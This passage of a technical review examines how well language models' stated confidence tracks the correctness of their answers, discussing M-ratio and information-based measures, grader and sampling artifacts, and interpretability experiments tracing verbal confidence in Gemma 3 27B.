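Even with these precautions, the M-ratio is unsuitable for free-form questions. A model naming the capital of a country does not choose between two answers, so it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. Without those rates, d' is undefined and the M-ratio has no denominator. The M-ratio is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions with more than two options because, like most of the measures in Rahnev's comparison, it applies only to two-choice tasks.

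A researcher can force the calculation by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as if they were the two kinds of question. Cacioli explains that this fails because both d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio, the M-ratio, is close to 1 whatever the model does. The small departures from 1 mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones. In Cacioli's data from four models, the ranking by forced M-ratio had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by this difference in spread. An earlier version of the paper reported such ratios as measures of efficiency, but Cacioli later withdrew them.

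Researchers can create a two-choice task by showing the model proposed answers, some right and some wrong, and asking whether each is correct. But an M-ratio from that task compares the model's confidence with its skill at judging answers, not with its skill at producing them.

Cacioli instead uses a measure from Dayan's paper, which needs only a record of whether each answer was right and how confident the model was:

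I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

The denominator, H(correct), is the entropy of correctness, which measures in bits how uncertain someone who knew only the overall accuracy would be about whether an answer is right. For an accuracy of a, it is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at 100%. The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much learning the confidence reduces this uncertainty on average. The ratio ranges from 0, when confidence provides no information about correctness, to 1, when it fully determines whether the answer is right.

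For the know-or-guess observer, the calculation is short:

- At 69% accuracy, the uncertainty before learning the confidence is 0.893 bits.
- On the 38% of questions with high confidence, every answer is right and no uncertainty remains. On the other 62%, half the answers are right and 1 bit remains. The average is 0.62 bits.
- Confidence has removed 0.893 − 0.62 = 0.273 bits, and 0.273 / 0.893 is about 0.31.

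Dayan gives 0.052 bits for the standard observer with the same accuracy, a ratio of about 0.06. The know-or-guess observer's confidence therefore carries about five times as much information, although the two observers' AUROCs are much closer, at 0.775 and 0.66.

Real people can have low ratios even when their confidence looks useful. Dayan's worked example is a volunteer who judged the tilt of striped patches and was right on 855 of 998 trials. Of the 420 more confident answers, 5 were wrong, compared with 138 of the other 578. Confidence removed 0.094 of the initial 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer was right, or about 16%.

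The measure doesn't assume bell curves and works for any number of options. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* tested it and related measures on people who matched faces. But the measure ignores the order of the confidence levels, so a model that reported high confidence on every wrong answer and low confidence on every right one would get a perfect score. Finer confidence scales also tend to raise the score. In small samples, the score is too high on average because chance creates some association between confidence and correctness. Cacioli estimates this excess by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, then subtracts it.

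The ratio also depends on question format. If accuracy is at least chance at every level of confidence, the know-or-guess observer has the highest possible ratio as well as the highest AUROC. At 69% accuracy, the highest possible ratio is 0.31 for two options, 0.62 for four and 1 for free-form answers. An observer that meets this condition at that accuracy could not reach a ratio of 0.4 on yes-or-no questions, but on free-form questions 0.4 would mean that its confidence carried less than half of the information it could have about which answers were correct.

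Dayan offers a second ratio, which divides the information in the confidence by the amount that the standard observer would transmit at the same d'. Like the M-ratio, it has a benchmark of 1 but relies on the same bell-curve assumptions, and the know-or-guess observer scores about 5. It is also undefined for free-form questions, because it depends on d'. Researchers can therefore measure how informative a model's free-form confidence is, but they have to specify how the model arrives at its answers before they can call that confidence more informative than the answers predict.

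## Measured ratios in language models and the errors that distort them

Two-choice tasks avoid this difficulty because the answers alone give a d', from which the standard model predicts how informative the confidence can be. Servajean and Servajean ran the most careful test of this kind on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In a sentiment task, the model decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, with human labels as the answer key. In a source task, it decided whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and in a missing-word task, whether someone had removed a "the". The models judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the others. Each sentence went into a new conversation, and a single prompt asked for both the answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

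| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 (0.66–0.73) | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.85 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.73 |
| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 (0.59–0.72) | 0.63 |
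| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 0.67 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 (0.62–0.79) | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) | 0.55 |

All nine ratios, and the upper ends of their intervals, are below 1. The sentences surely differ in difficulty, which tends to inflate the M-ratio, so the true values may be even lower. Heavy-tailed evidence lowers the M-ratio instead. In Miyoshi and colleagues' simulations, it reduced a true ratio of 1 to 0.76 or 0.84. GPT-5's confidence could therefore be based on all the information its answers are based on, even though its measured ratios are 0.83 to 0.87. A large surplus, such as the ratio of about 3 in the 100-question example, is much harder to reconcile with these results.

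The table also shows why AUROC alone can mislead. DeepSeek has a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral has on source (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's AUROC is higher because it is better at the sentiment task, not because it makes better use of the evidence in its confidence ratings. Across the nine cases, AUROC and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9.

The sentiment task produced a result that resembles the 100-question puzzle on a small scale. Mistral and DeepSeek were right less than half the time when they gave the lowest confidence rating, which they did on 1.9% and 0.8% of trials respectively. Servajean and Servajean point out that the positions of the criterion and the confidence thresholds can explain this. In a related run of the same task, Mistral's criterion lay 0.39 standard deviations from neutral. A biased criterion can produce the pattern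 even if the answer and the confidence rating come from a single signal. When the evidence falls between the neutral point and the criterion, the model gives the answer that the evidence slightly disfavours. That answer is wrong more often than not, and it gets a low rating because the evidence is close to the criterion.

### One signal in simple image tasks

In a Google DeepMind study, *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues looked directly for the single signal that the standard model assumes. They gave models simple images and asked two-choice questions, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They recorded the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. The sign of this difference determines the answer, and they used its size as the measure of confidence.

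In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was higher when the difference was larger, even among images of equal difficulty. As the images became easier, the difference grew on right answers but shrank on wrong ones. This is the pattern we would expect from a single noisy signal. On an easy image, the evidence usually falls far on the correct side of the criterion. An error happens only when noise pushes the evidence across, and the evidence rarely ends up far past the criterion, so errors on easy images should come with low confidence.

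Kumaran and colleagues found similar patterns in the other models they tested, but not in complex visual reasoning, where the score difference still predicted correctness. The simple-image results are relevant to excess sensitivity even without an M-ratio. If one number determines both the answer and the confidence, the confidence cannot contain extra information, so any ratio above 1 would have to come from mixed difficulty, a biased criterion or the shape of the evidence curves. However, the model produces stated confidence separately and could use other information to do so.

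### Too few errors to measure

Nobody appears to have published a two-choice M-ratio for the newest models. Their accuracy would make one hard to obtain, because testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones requires some wrong answers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) describes a plan to calculate M-ratios from a task in which models chose the larger of two numbers. Four models scored at least 99.9%, and the paper reported that the ratio could not be evaluated.

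Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, found the same problem in a test using invented patients. The models had to decide whether each patient's symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to depression. GPT-5.5 made no errors on the 108 trials that had a right answer, so its AUROC was undefined. The small model gpt-4.1-nano was 93.5% accurate and had an AUROC of 0.88, close to the limit of about 0.90 for that accuracy. Its M-ratio of 0.31 nevertheless makes the loss of information look severe.

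These two results are hard to reconcile, probably because the model made only seven errors, all on Alzheimer-type cases. The 108 trials also came from only 36 patient descriptions, each presented in three formats. With so few errors, a ratio of 3 would be no more reliable than this 0.31. Nazzal treats the ratio as exploratory.

### Coarse confidence ratings

Models often use only a small part of the rating scale. Outside the sentiment task, Mistral essentially used two of the five ratings. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), one model never chose rating 6 in 12,000 trials, and another chose rating 1 only three times. Coarse ratings produce many ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. On the missing-word task, Mistral's meta-d' of 0.86 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 with finely graded confidence, but its actual AUROC was 0.55. Meta-d' is less affected because the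 fit accounts for the positions of the thresholds.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. The models used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Because these answers all have the same rating, the rating cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

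The reported M-ratios ranged from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, and they changed with the confidence scale. A 0–20 scale raised every model's ratio by 0.03 to 0.08. On a 60–100 scale, the ratios fell to between 0.43 and 0.69 because the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. Accuracy stayed stable when the number of steps changed, so the gain from the 0–20 scale did not come from better answers.

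However, these ratios do not compare confidence with answers. The tasks are not two-choice, and Dai and Wang calculate both d' and meta-d' from the confidence ratings. For d', they take the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off and the share of wrong answers above it, convert both shares to z-scores, and subtract the second from the first. For meta-d', they use the same formula with a high cut-off, 90% or 95% of the way up the scale.

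Suppose 70% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones lie above the first cut-off, which gives a d' of 1.05. Suppose also that 40% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones lie above the second, which gives a meta-d' of 0.92. The ratio is 0.88 only because the ratings separate right from wrong answers slightly less well near the top of the scale, not because information was lost between the answer and the confidence rating. If the two cut-offs were the same, the ratio would be exactly 1 for any model.

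Dividing each model's published meta-d' by its published ratio recovers the d' in the denominator, which is between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models, even though their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. In a two-choice task, those accuracies would correspond to d' values of about 0.9 and 1.8. The denominator therefore doesn't correct for differences in skill, and the ratio carries almost the same information as meta-d' alone.

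The effect of the scale is more believable, but the fixed cut-off may exaggerate it. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95. This is above a 90% cut-off on the scale from 0 to 100, but below it on the scale from 60 to 100, where 95 is only 87.5% of the way up. The measured sensitivity can therefore change even when the model gives the same answers the same ratings. Either way, a ratio that moves by 0.2 when the instructions change is a poor basis for claims about a small surplus.

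### Ratios above 1 for Llama-3-8B

In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) reported ratios well above 1. Cacioli tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 trivia questions from four subject areas, using the log-probability of each answer as the model's confidence. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Cacioli ran the model on the same questions in a 16-bit format and in a format with about five bits per weight.

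| Subject | d', 5-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | d', 16-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 0.68 |
| Science | 0.37 | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.41 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| History | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

In the 5-bit format, the ratio for arts was 0.61, the lowest of the four subjects. In the 16-bit format, it was 1.54, which would suggest that confidence contained about 50% more information than the answers. The ratio rose because d' fell from 0.89 to 0.56 while meta-d' rose from 0.54 to 0.86. The AUROC for arts fell slightly. Cacioli sampled the answers at temperature 1, so part of the change may be ordinary variation between runs, unrelated to the number format.

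The ratio for science was above 1 in both formats, but it was 0.79 on an earlier set of questions with the same model in the 5-bit format. Every d' in the table is also below 1, and dividing by such small values magnifies errors in meta-d'. When Cacioli compared the science meta-d' of two retrained versions of the model, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to 0.42. If both versions contributed equally to that uncertainty, a single meta-d' is uncertain by about 0.3. Dividing by a d' of 0.46 gives an uncertainty of nearly 0.7 in the ratio, so the true value behind 1.44 could easily be below 1. The highest ratio in the study, 1.63, came from a retrained version with a d' of only 0.38.

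Naming a painter or an element is not a two-choice task, and Cacioli later judged the M-ratio undefined for such questions. More data would therefore not have made these ratios valid.

The ratio's instability also undermined an experiment in which Cacioli gave the model extra training in science because its science ratio had been low on the earlier questions. The training doubled the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong science answers, but meta-d' did not improve. The 16-bit version of the model, where training started, already had a science ratio of 1.44, so the supposed weakness had disappeared before the training began.

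### Answers that the model does not favour

Sampling can create a surplus even when the formula is correct. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to one answer on every yes-or-no question, and that answer is right 70% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model always gives the favoured answer, so its accuracy is 70%. Its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence never varies.

At temperature 1, the same model gives the favoured answer on about 70 of 100 questions and gets 49 of them right. On the other 30 it gives the answer it assigns a lower probability and gets only 9 (30%) right, far below chance. Accuracy drops to 58%. With the probability of the given answer as confidence, the AUROC rises to 0.67, above even the know-or-guess limit of 0.64 for this accuracy. It rises because random sampling made some of the answers worse, and those answers have lower probabilities. The model has no information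 that greedy decoding would have left out of its answers.

This is the language-model version of the drifting criterion in human experiments. It may explain a result in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, in which Cacioli ran four models at seven temperatures. Raising the temperature lowered the accuracy of all four, but the information score of three barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. For the fourth, the base version of Llama-3-8B, confidence became much more informative as accuracy fell. Cacioli did not test whether sampling was the reason.

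### Graders that reject correct answers

The same study contains the clearest example of a finding that came from faulty grading. Cacioli asked the four models 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions. A program marked an answer correct if its text exactly matched an accepted answer or was at least 85% similar to one.

This rule can mark a correct answer wrong because it is long. If the accepted answer is "George Washington", the program rejects "George Washington, the first US president" because the similarity is only about 59%, as more than half of the response's characters have no counterpart. Cacioli later concluded that the grader had penalised the most verbose of the four models.

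Before the correction, ranking the four models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. Cacioli offered the sensible explanation that a weak model makes many obvious mistakes, which get low confidence, while a strong model's remaining mistakes are near misses that are hard to tell from right answers.

Cacioli then changed the grader to accept answers that contain an accepted answer. The correction raised accuracy on TriviaQA for all four models, but by very different amounts:

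| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 13.3 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 42.8% | 47.8% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 4.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 2.7 |

Mistral's information score, the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes, fell from 0.328 to 0.206, and the model dropped from first place to third. The rank correlation between accuracy and information went from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and to 0 on Natural Questions. The near-miss explanation was plausible, but little of the pattern it was meant to explain remained, and Cacioli withdrew the claim that less accurate models monitor themselves better.

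Some results held under the new grader. The most informative confidence still removed about twice as large a share of the uncertainty as the least informative, and Gemma's was still the least informative on both collections. Science remained the weakest subject for every model. Models with higher information scores also gained more accuracy from answering only the half of the questions they were more confident about. For the base Llama model, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. But in a further check of 630 responses, 18.4% of the answers the new grader still rejected were correct, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

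### How answer length can imitate good confidence

A faulty grader can bias the measured AUROC as well as add noise if its mistakes depend on something that also affects confidence. For example, a model might give 60 right and 40 wrong answers, with half of each group short and half long. If its confidence is high on short answers and low on long ones, regardless of correctness, its true AUROC is 0.5.

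Now a grader rejects every long answer. It accepts only the 30 short right answers, all of which have high confidence. Of the 70 answers it rejects, 50 have low confidence. The measured AUROC is 0.86, although the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured accuracy falls from 60% to 30%. The grader's errors lower apparent skill and raise apparent sensitivity, so they can be mistaken for excess sensitivity.

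Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC is systematically too high or too low if a grader's errors and the model's confidence depend on a common factor. Errors unrelated to confidence add noise and at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any source of confidence. The researchers also compared eight measures of confidence or uncertainty across four models, four sets of questions and seven graders, and found that the ranking of the measures changed with the grader.

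The study's most telling comparison used answer length alone as a measure of uncertainty. Length competed well with proper confidence measures under graders that count overlapping words or compare the meanings of whole texts numerically, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. The rankings of sequence probability, averaged token probability and trained probes also shifted a lot between graders. Sequence probability isn't averaged over tokens, so it falls as an answer gets longer. Probes face an additional risk because they learn from the grader's labels. A probe that has learned to detect long answers will appear to detect wrong ones if the same grader also marks the test.

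To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed with the human judges most closely. For several of the word-overlap graders, agreement depended heavily on the chosen pass mark. But if the same model supplies both the grades and the confidence, the two may share mistakes. A judge and a confidence measure might also both respond to an assured writing style, which would be harder to notice than a shared response to length.

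### Checks for a ratio above 1

A reported ratio above 1 deserves attention as evidence of excess sensitivity if it passes these checks:

- The task offers two choices, and d' comes from the answers, not from the confidence ratings.
- The d' is above 1, and the model made enough errors for the 95% interval of the ratio to lie above 1. The *metasignal* software can calculate intervals by resampling the trials.
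- The model gave the answers it considered most likely. If the researcher sampled them, the surplus should remain under greedy decoding.
- People have checked a sample of the grades for each model, including answers marked wrong, and answer length alone does not predict the grades.
- The ratio stays above 1 with new questions, another confidence scale and another number format.
- It also stays above 1 among questions of similar difficulty and under a different assumption about the shape of the evidence curves.

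## Separate routes to the answer and to the stated confidence

If a language model's M-ratio passed all these checks, its confidence would probably contain information that its answers did not use. That information would have to reach the confidence by a path that bypassed the answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, describe three accounts of how a decision-maker could produce confidence, and two of them include such a path.

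### Three accounts of confidence

All three accounts describe a two-choice task and use two internal signals. The answer is "yes" if the decision signal is above zero and "no" if it is below. The confidence signal is an input to the estimated probability that the answer is right.

In the **first-order account**, the two signals are identical, as in standard signal detection theory. Confidence therefore never falls below 50%, a first-order observer cannot detect its own errors, and under the standard assumptions its true M-ratio cannot exceed 1.

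In the **post-decisional account**, the confidence signal is the decision signal plus evidence that arrives after the answer. Suppose the decision signal is 0.3, so the observer answers "yes". If the later evidence is −1, the total is −0.7, which favours "no". Confidence in "yes" then drops below 50%, and the observer has detected a probable error. The M-ratio can exceed 1 because the later evidence improves the confidence but comes too late to improve the answer.

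In the **second-order account**, the confidence signal is a separate sample of evidence about the same question, partly correlated with the decision signal. The observer cannot inspect the decision signal directly, so it judges its own answer much as it would judge another person's, using the confidence signal, the answer, and how reliable such answers usually are. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence was about 70% even when the confidence signal favoured neither option, because the observer's answers were usually right. The observer can also detect its own errors, and the M-ratio can exceed 1.

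This account predicts that people's confidence ratings are more informative if given after answering, when the answer can serve as evidence. Fleming and Daw found that pattern in a published experiment with anagrams. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two more experiments in which people's metacognitive efficiency rose when their responses could inform their ratings.

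A second-order observer can also do worse than a first-order one. Rollwage and Fleming (2021), in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition*, simulated observers whose two signals differed in correlation and noise:

| Correlation between the signals | Noise variance of the confidence signal, relative to the decision signal | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 |
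| 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.04 | 0.4 |

In the first four rows, the confidence signal is no more accurate than the decision signal. The ratio is above 1 because the observer uses only the decision signal to choose an answer, but uses both the confidence signal and the chosen answer to rate it. In the last three rows, the confidence signal is noisier and adds little new information. Finding a separate route in a language model therefore doesn't show that its M-ratio is above 1. Even nearly independent signals gave a ratio of only 1.4, so a ratio of about 3, as in the 100-question example, would require a confidence signal much more accurate than the decision signal.

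### Tracing a confidence rating through Gemma 3 27B

The first-order account implies that a language model's verbal confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced its answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model first answered trivia questions, 77% of them correctly. A second prompt then presented the question, the model's answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model then gave its rating.

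The model could work out its confidence at this final colon, once it has processed the request for a rating. Or it could do so earlier, at the line break, which is the post-answer position. Attention only reaches backwards, so the activation at the post-answer position cannot depend on a request that comes later. If that activation contains a confidence signal that the model goes on to use, the model evaluated its answer before anyone asked for a rating. (The prompt's opening line does mention an earlier answer by the model, which may hint that an evaluation will follow.)

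Kumaran and colleagues built a steering vector by averaging the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflected the rating and not whether the answer was right. Adding it at the post-answer position raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at a control position, the token just after the line break, had no effect.

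**Patching.** The researchers then replaced the answer's tokens with average vectors, which removed the information about the answer. High confidence ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the post-answer position in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the control position recovered none. The recovery was partial, but every other position still had the corrupted information.

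To test whether the post-answer activation restored confidence only because it contained the content of the answer, the researchers copied the activation from one question to another of similar length. The recipient's confidence rating fell when the donor question had a low rating and the recipient a high one, and rose when the ratings were reversed. These shifts were larger than the changes caused by swaps between questions with similar ratings, so the activation carries a confidence signal that transfers to an unrelated question.

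Finally, the researchers blocked attention so that certain positions could not draw information from others. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9.

- Blocking the final colon from the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control.
- Blocking the final colon from the post-answer position changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36.
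- Blocking the post-answer position from the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28.

Together, the experiments trace a path from the answer's tokens to the post-answer position in layers 21 to 28, and from there to the final colon in layers 30 to 36, but information also takes other paths. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link between the post-answer position and the colon had no effect, probably because information could pass through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Blocking every later position from drawing on the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the post-answer position could draw on it, 40% changed, so the path accounts for a large part of the rating but not all of it.

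The post-answer position also mattered for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Magistral, however, replacing the post-answer activation with an average did not affect the rating. The reasoning text, especially towards its end, contained much of the same information, so the model apparently had a second source.

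### The position that generates the answer

Kumaran and colleagues also intervened at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation at this position affected the rating no more than they did at the control position, and a probe could decode the rating only weakly there. They conclude that verbal confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, in line with the second-order account.

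The experiments support a separate computation, but the evidence for separate information is weaker. The position before the answer generates only the first token. The probabilities of later tokens come from positions inside the answer, and steering at the last answer token did change the rating. The evaluation might also be a separate, later computation that uses largely the same stored facts that produced the answer.

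The position before the answer also contains usable information about confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B four-option questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. Steering at the last token before the answer moved the share of declined questions from 66.5% to 7.0%. Declining is one of the possible answers in this task, so it is unsurprising that the position that generates the answer controls it. The study also found that activations at this position contain more information about confidence than either verbal confidence or log-probability. Some of this additional information therefore exists before the model has an answer to evaluate.

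### Stated confidence and correctness

Kumaran and colleagues tested how well the log-probabilities of Gemma's trivia answers predicted its verbal confidence. They calculated six measures from the token log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in the confidence ratings, much less than expected if the ratings were a readout of the log-probabilities. The post-answer activation explained a further 38%.

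The 10% may be somewhat too low. The regression was linear and would miss a curved relationship, and the log-probabilities came from the run that produced the answers, not from the one that produced the ratings. The ratings also varied between the two runs, with a correlation of 0.63, so one set explained only 40% of the variance in the other. But 10% is well below 40%, so it seems safe to say that Gemma's ratings are more than a report of its token probabilities.

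However, the 38% is variance in the ratings, and ratings can vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. Verbal confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average log-probability. These results give no sign that the separate evaluation is better informed than the process that produced the answer. They also don't establish that log-probability is better, because the gap is small and Kim and Kang showed that a change in the measurement procedure can reverse the order of the two.

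### When two imperfect signals are better than one

A worse signal can still improve a better one if they make different mistakes. For example, an answer may have a low log-probability because its wording is unusual, and an evaluation that ignores wording could correct for this.

The gain can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose both signals follow bell curves, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. The first separates right answers from wrong ones by s₁ standard deviations, and the second by s₂. If r is the correlation between the signals among answers that are all right or all wrong, the best weighted sum of the two has a separation s given by

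s² = s₁² + (s₂ − r s₁)² / (1 − r²)

The second term is the gain from the second signal. It is zero only when s₂ = r s₁. A noisy copy of the first signal meets this condition because the added noise reduces the copy's separation and its correlation with the original by the same factor. Otherwise, the combination is better than the first signal alone.

An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a separation of 0.95, and one of 0.71 to a separation of 0.78. The best combination then has the following AUROC:

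| Correlation r | AUROC of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.82 | 0.75 |

Gemma's ratings and average log-probabilities had an overall correlation of only 0.29, and part of that correlation arises because both tend to be higher on right answers. With r at about 0.2, combining the two could reach 0.79, a useful improvement. The true figure could differ because real ratings are coarse and do not follow bell curves.

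Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested for such a gain in four other combinations of model and prompt, some with newer models. Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice questions from two datasets without writing out their reasoning. Across the eight pairings of model and dataset, AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for log-probability and from 0.53 to 0.65 for verbal confidence on a ten-category scale. Kumaran then removed the part of the verbal ratings that log-probability could predict linearly. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, which is chance level, so verbal confidence appeared to add no information about correctness beyond what log-probability already provided.

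In a second stage, each model was shown its earlier answer and had to decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The remainder did predict this decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, even though the model had rated its confidence before it was told that it could decline. Kumaran therefore describes verbal confidence as a signal of readiness to commit to an answer.

Activations at the post-answer position fit this description. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe at that position predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, about the same as a combination of log-probability and two kinds of verbal rating. If Gemma 3's activations are similar, much of the unexplained 38% may concern how likely the model is to stand by an answer.

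The result may not extend to every task. The log-probability of the chosen answer measures the model's preference well when the options are fixed, but it also reflects wording when answers are free-form, so verbal confidence has more room to improve on it there. The result may also not extend to reasoning models. In Kumaran's tests of these models, verbal confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven comparisons. But log-probability is a poor benchmark for them, because it covers a single token while the model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning.

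Rounding also hides some of the information in the verbal route. A model that writes "95" may have given "85" nearly as much probability, but the written number doesn't show this. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a method that uses the probability of every possible digit to turn the rating into a continuous value. Its results with Qwen3-32B suggest that these digit probabilities carry useful information beyond the token probabilities of the answer. A separate evaluation may therefore add a little information about correctness in some tasks, but results so far don't show a large gain.

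### A single signal in simple decisions

In simple image tasks, as described earlier, the difference between a model's scores for the two answers behaves much like the decision signal of the first-order account. Kumaran and colleagues, in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this by looking for four signatures:

1. The model chooses an answer more often as the evidence for it gets stronger.
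2. The score difference grows with the strength of the evidence and changes sign when the evidence favours the other answer.
3. Among questions of equal difficulty, answers with a larger score difference are more often right.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the score difference rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this the folded-X pattern.

The last two signatures require the signal to vary among equally difficult questions. In people, noise in the senses provides this variation, but a model computes the same scores every time it processes the same image. The researchers therefore generated many equally difficult images, for example with the same difference in contrast but different random textures.

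Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four signatures when it compared the contrast of two patches, compared the sizes of two circles, and judged whether a shape was angular or round. In the contrast task, the size of the score difference rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence on right answers and fell by 1.11 on wrong ones. The folded-X pattern also appeared when the model decided which of two cities has more people. The model was right on only 62% of 50,000 pairs, so the pattern does not depend on it being good at the task. Two Gemma models and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that Gemma 3 12B's score difference stayed flat on wrong answers in the contrast task.

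The folded-X pattern did not appear when Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes with many objects, such as whether two groups were equal in number. The score difference still helped predict correctness, raising the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 over a prediction from the amount of blur, but on wrong answers it stayed flat or rose as the image became sharper. This doesn't refute the single-signal account, because the theory predicts the pattern only if the experimenter varies how strongly the evidence favours one answer, and blur removes information without favouring either. A model that misunderstands a question could also become more confident in its wrong answer as the image becomes sharper.

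A perfect folded-X pattern would not rule out a separate evaluation either, because Fleming and Daw showed that all three accounts produce it. In the post-decisional and second-order accounts, confidence in wrong answers falls as questions get easier because the additional evidence contradicts the answer more strongly. The signatures also concern the score difference, not the rating a model states afterwards, so they are compatible with the experiments on verbal confidence.

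Another test by Kumaran and colleagues does bear on later evaluation. They showed Qwen its answers from the contrast task and told it to decline whenever an answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. Qwen declined 87.7% of the time, and accuracy on the remaining answers was 99.95%, compared with 92.2% overall. Its decisions matched a simple rule, to decline the answers with the smallest score differences, in 91.6% of cases, but two unrelated policies that both declined this often would agree in 78% of cases. The score difference clearly influenced the decisions (AUROC 0.84), but other factors may have too.

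### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

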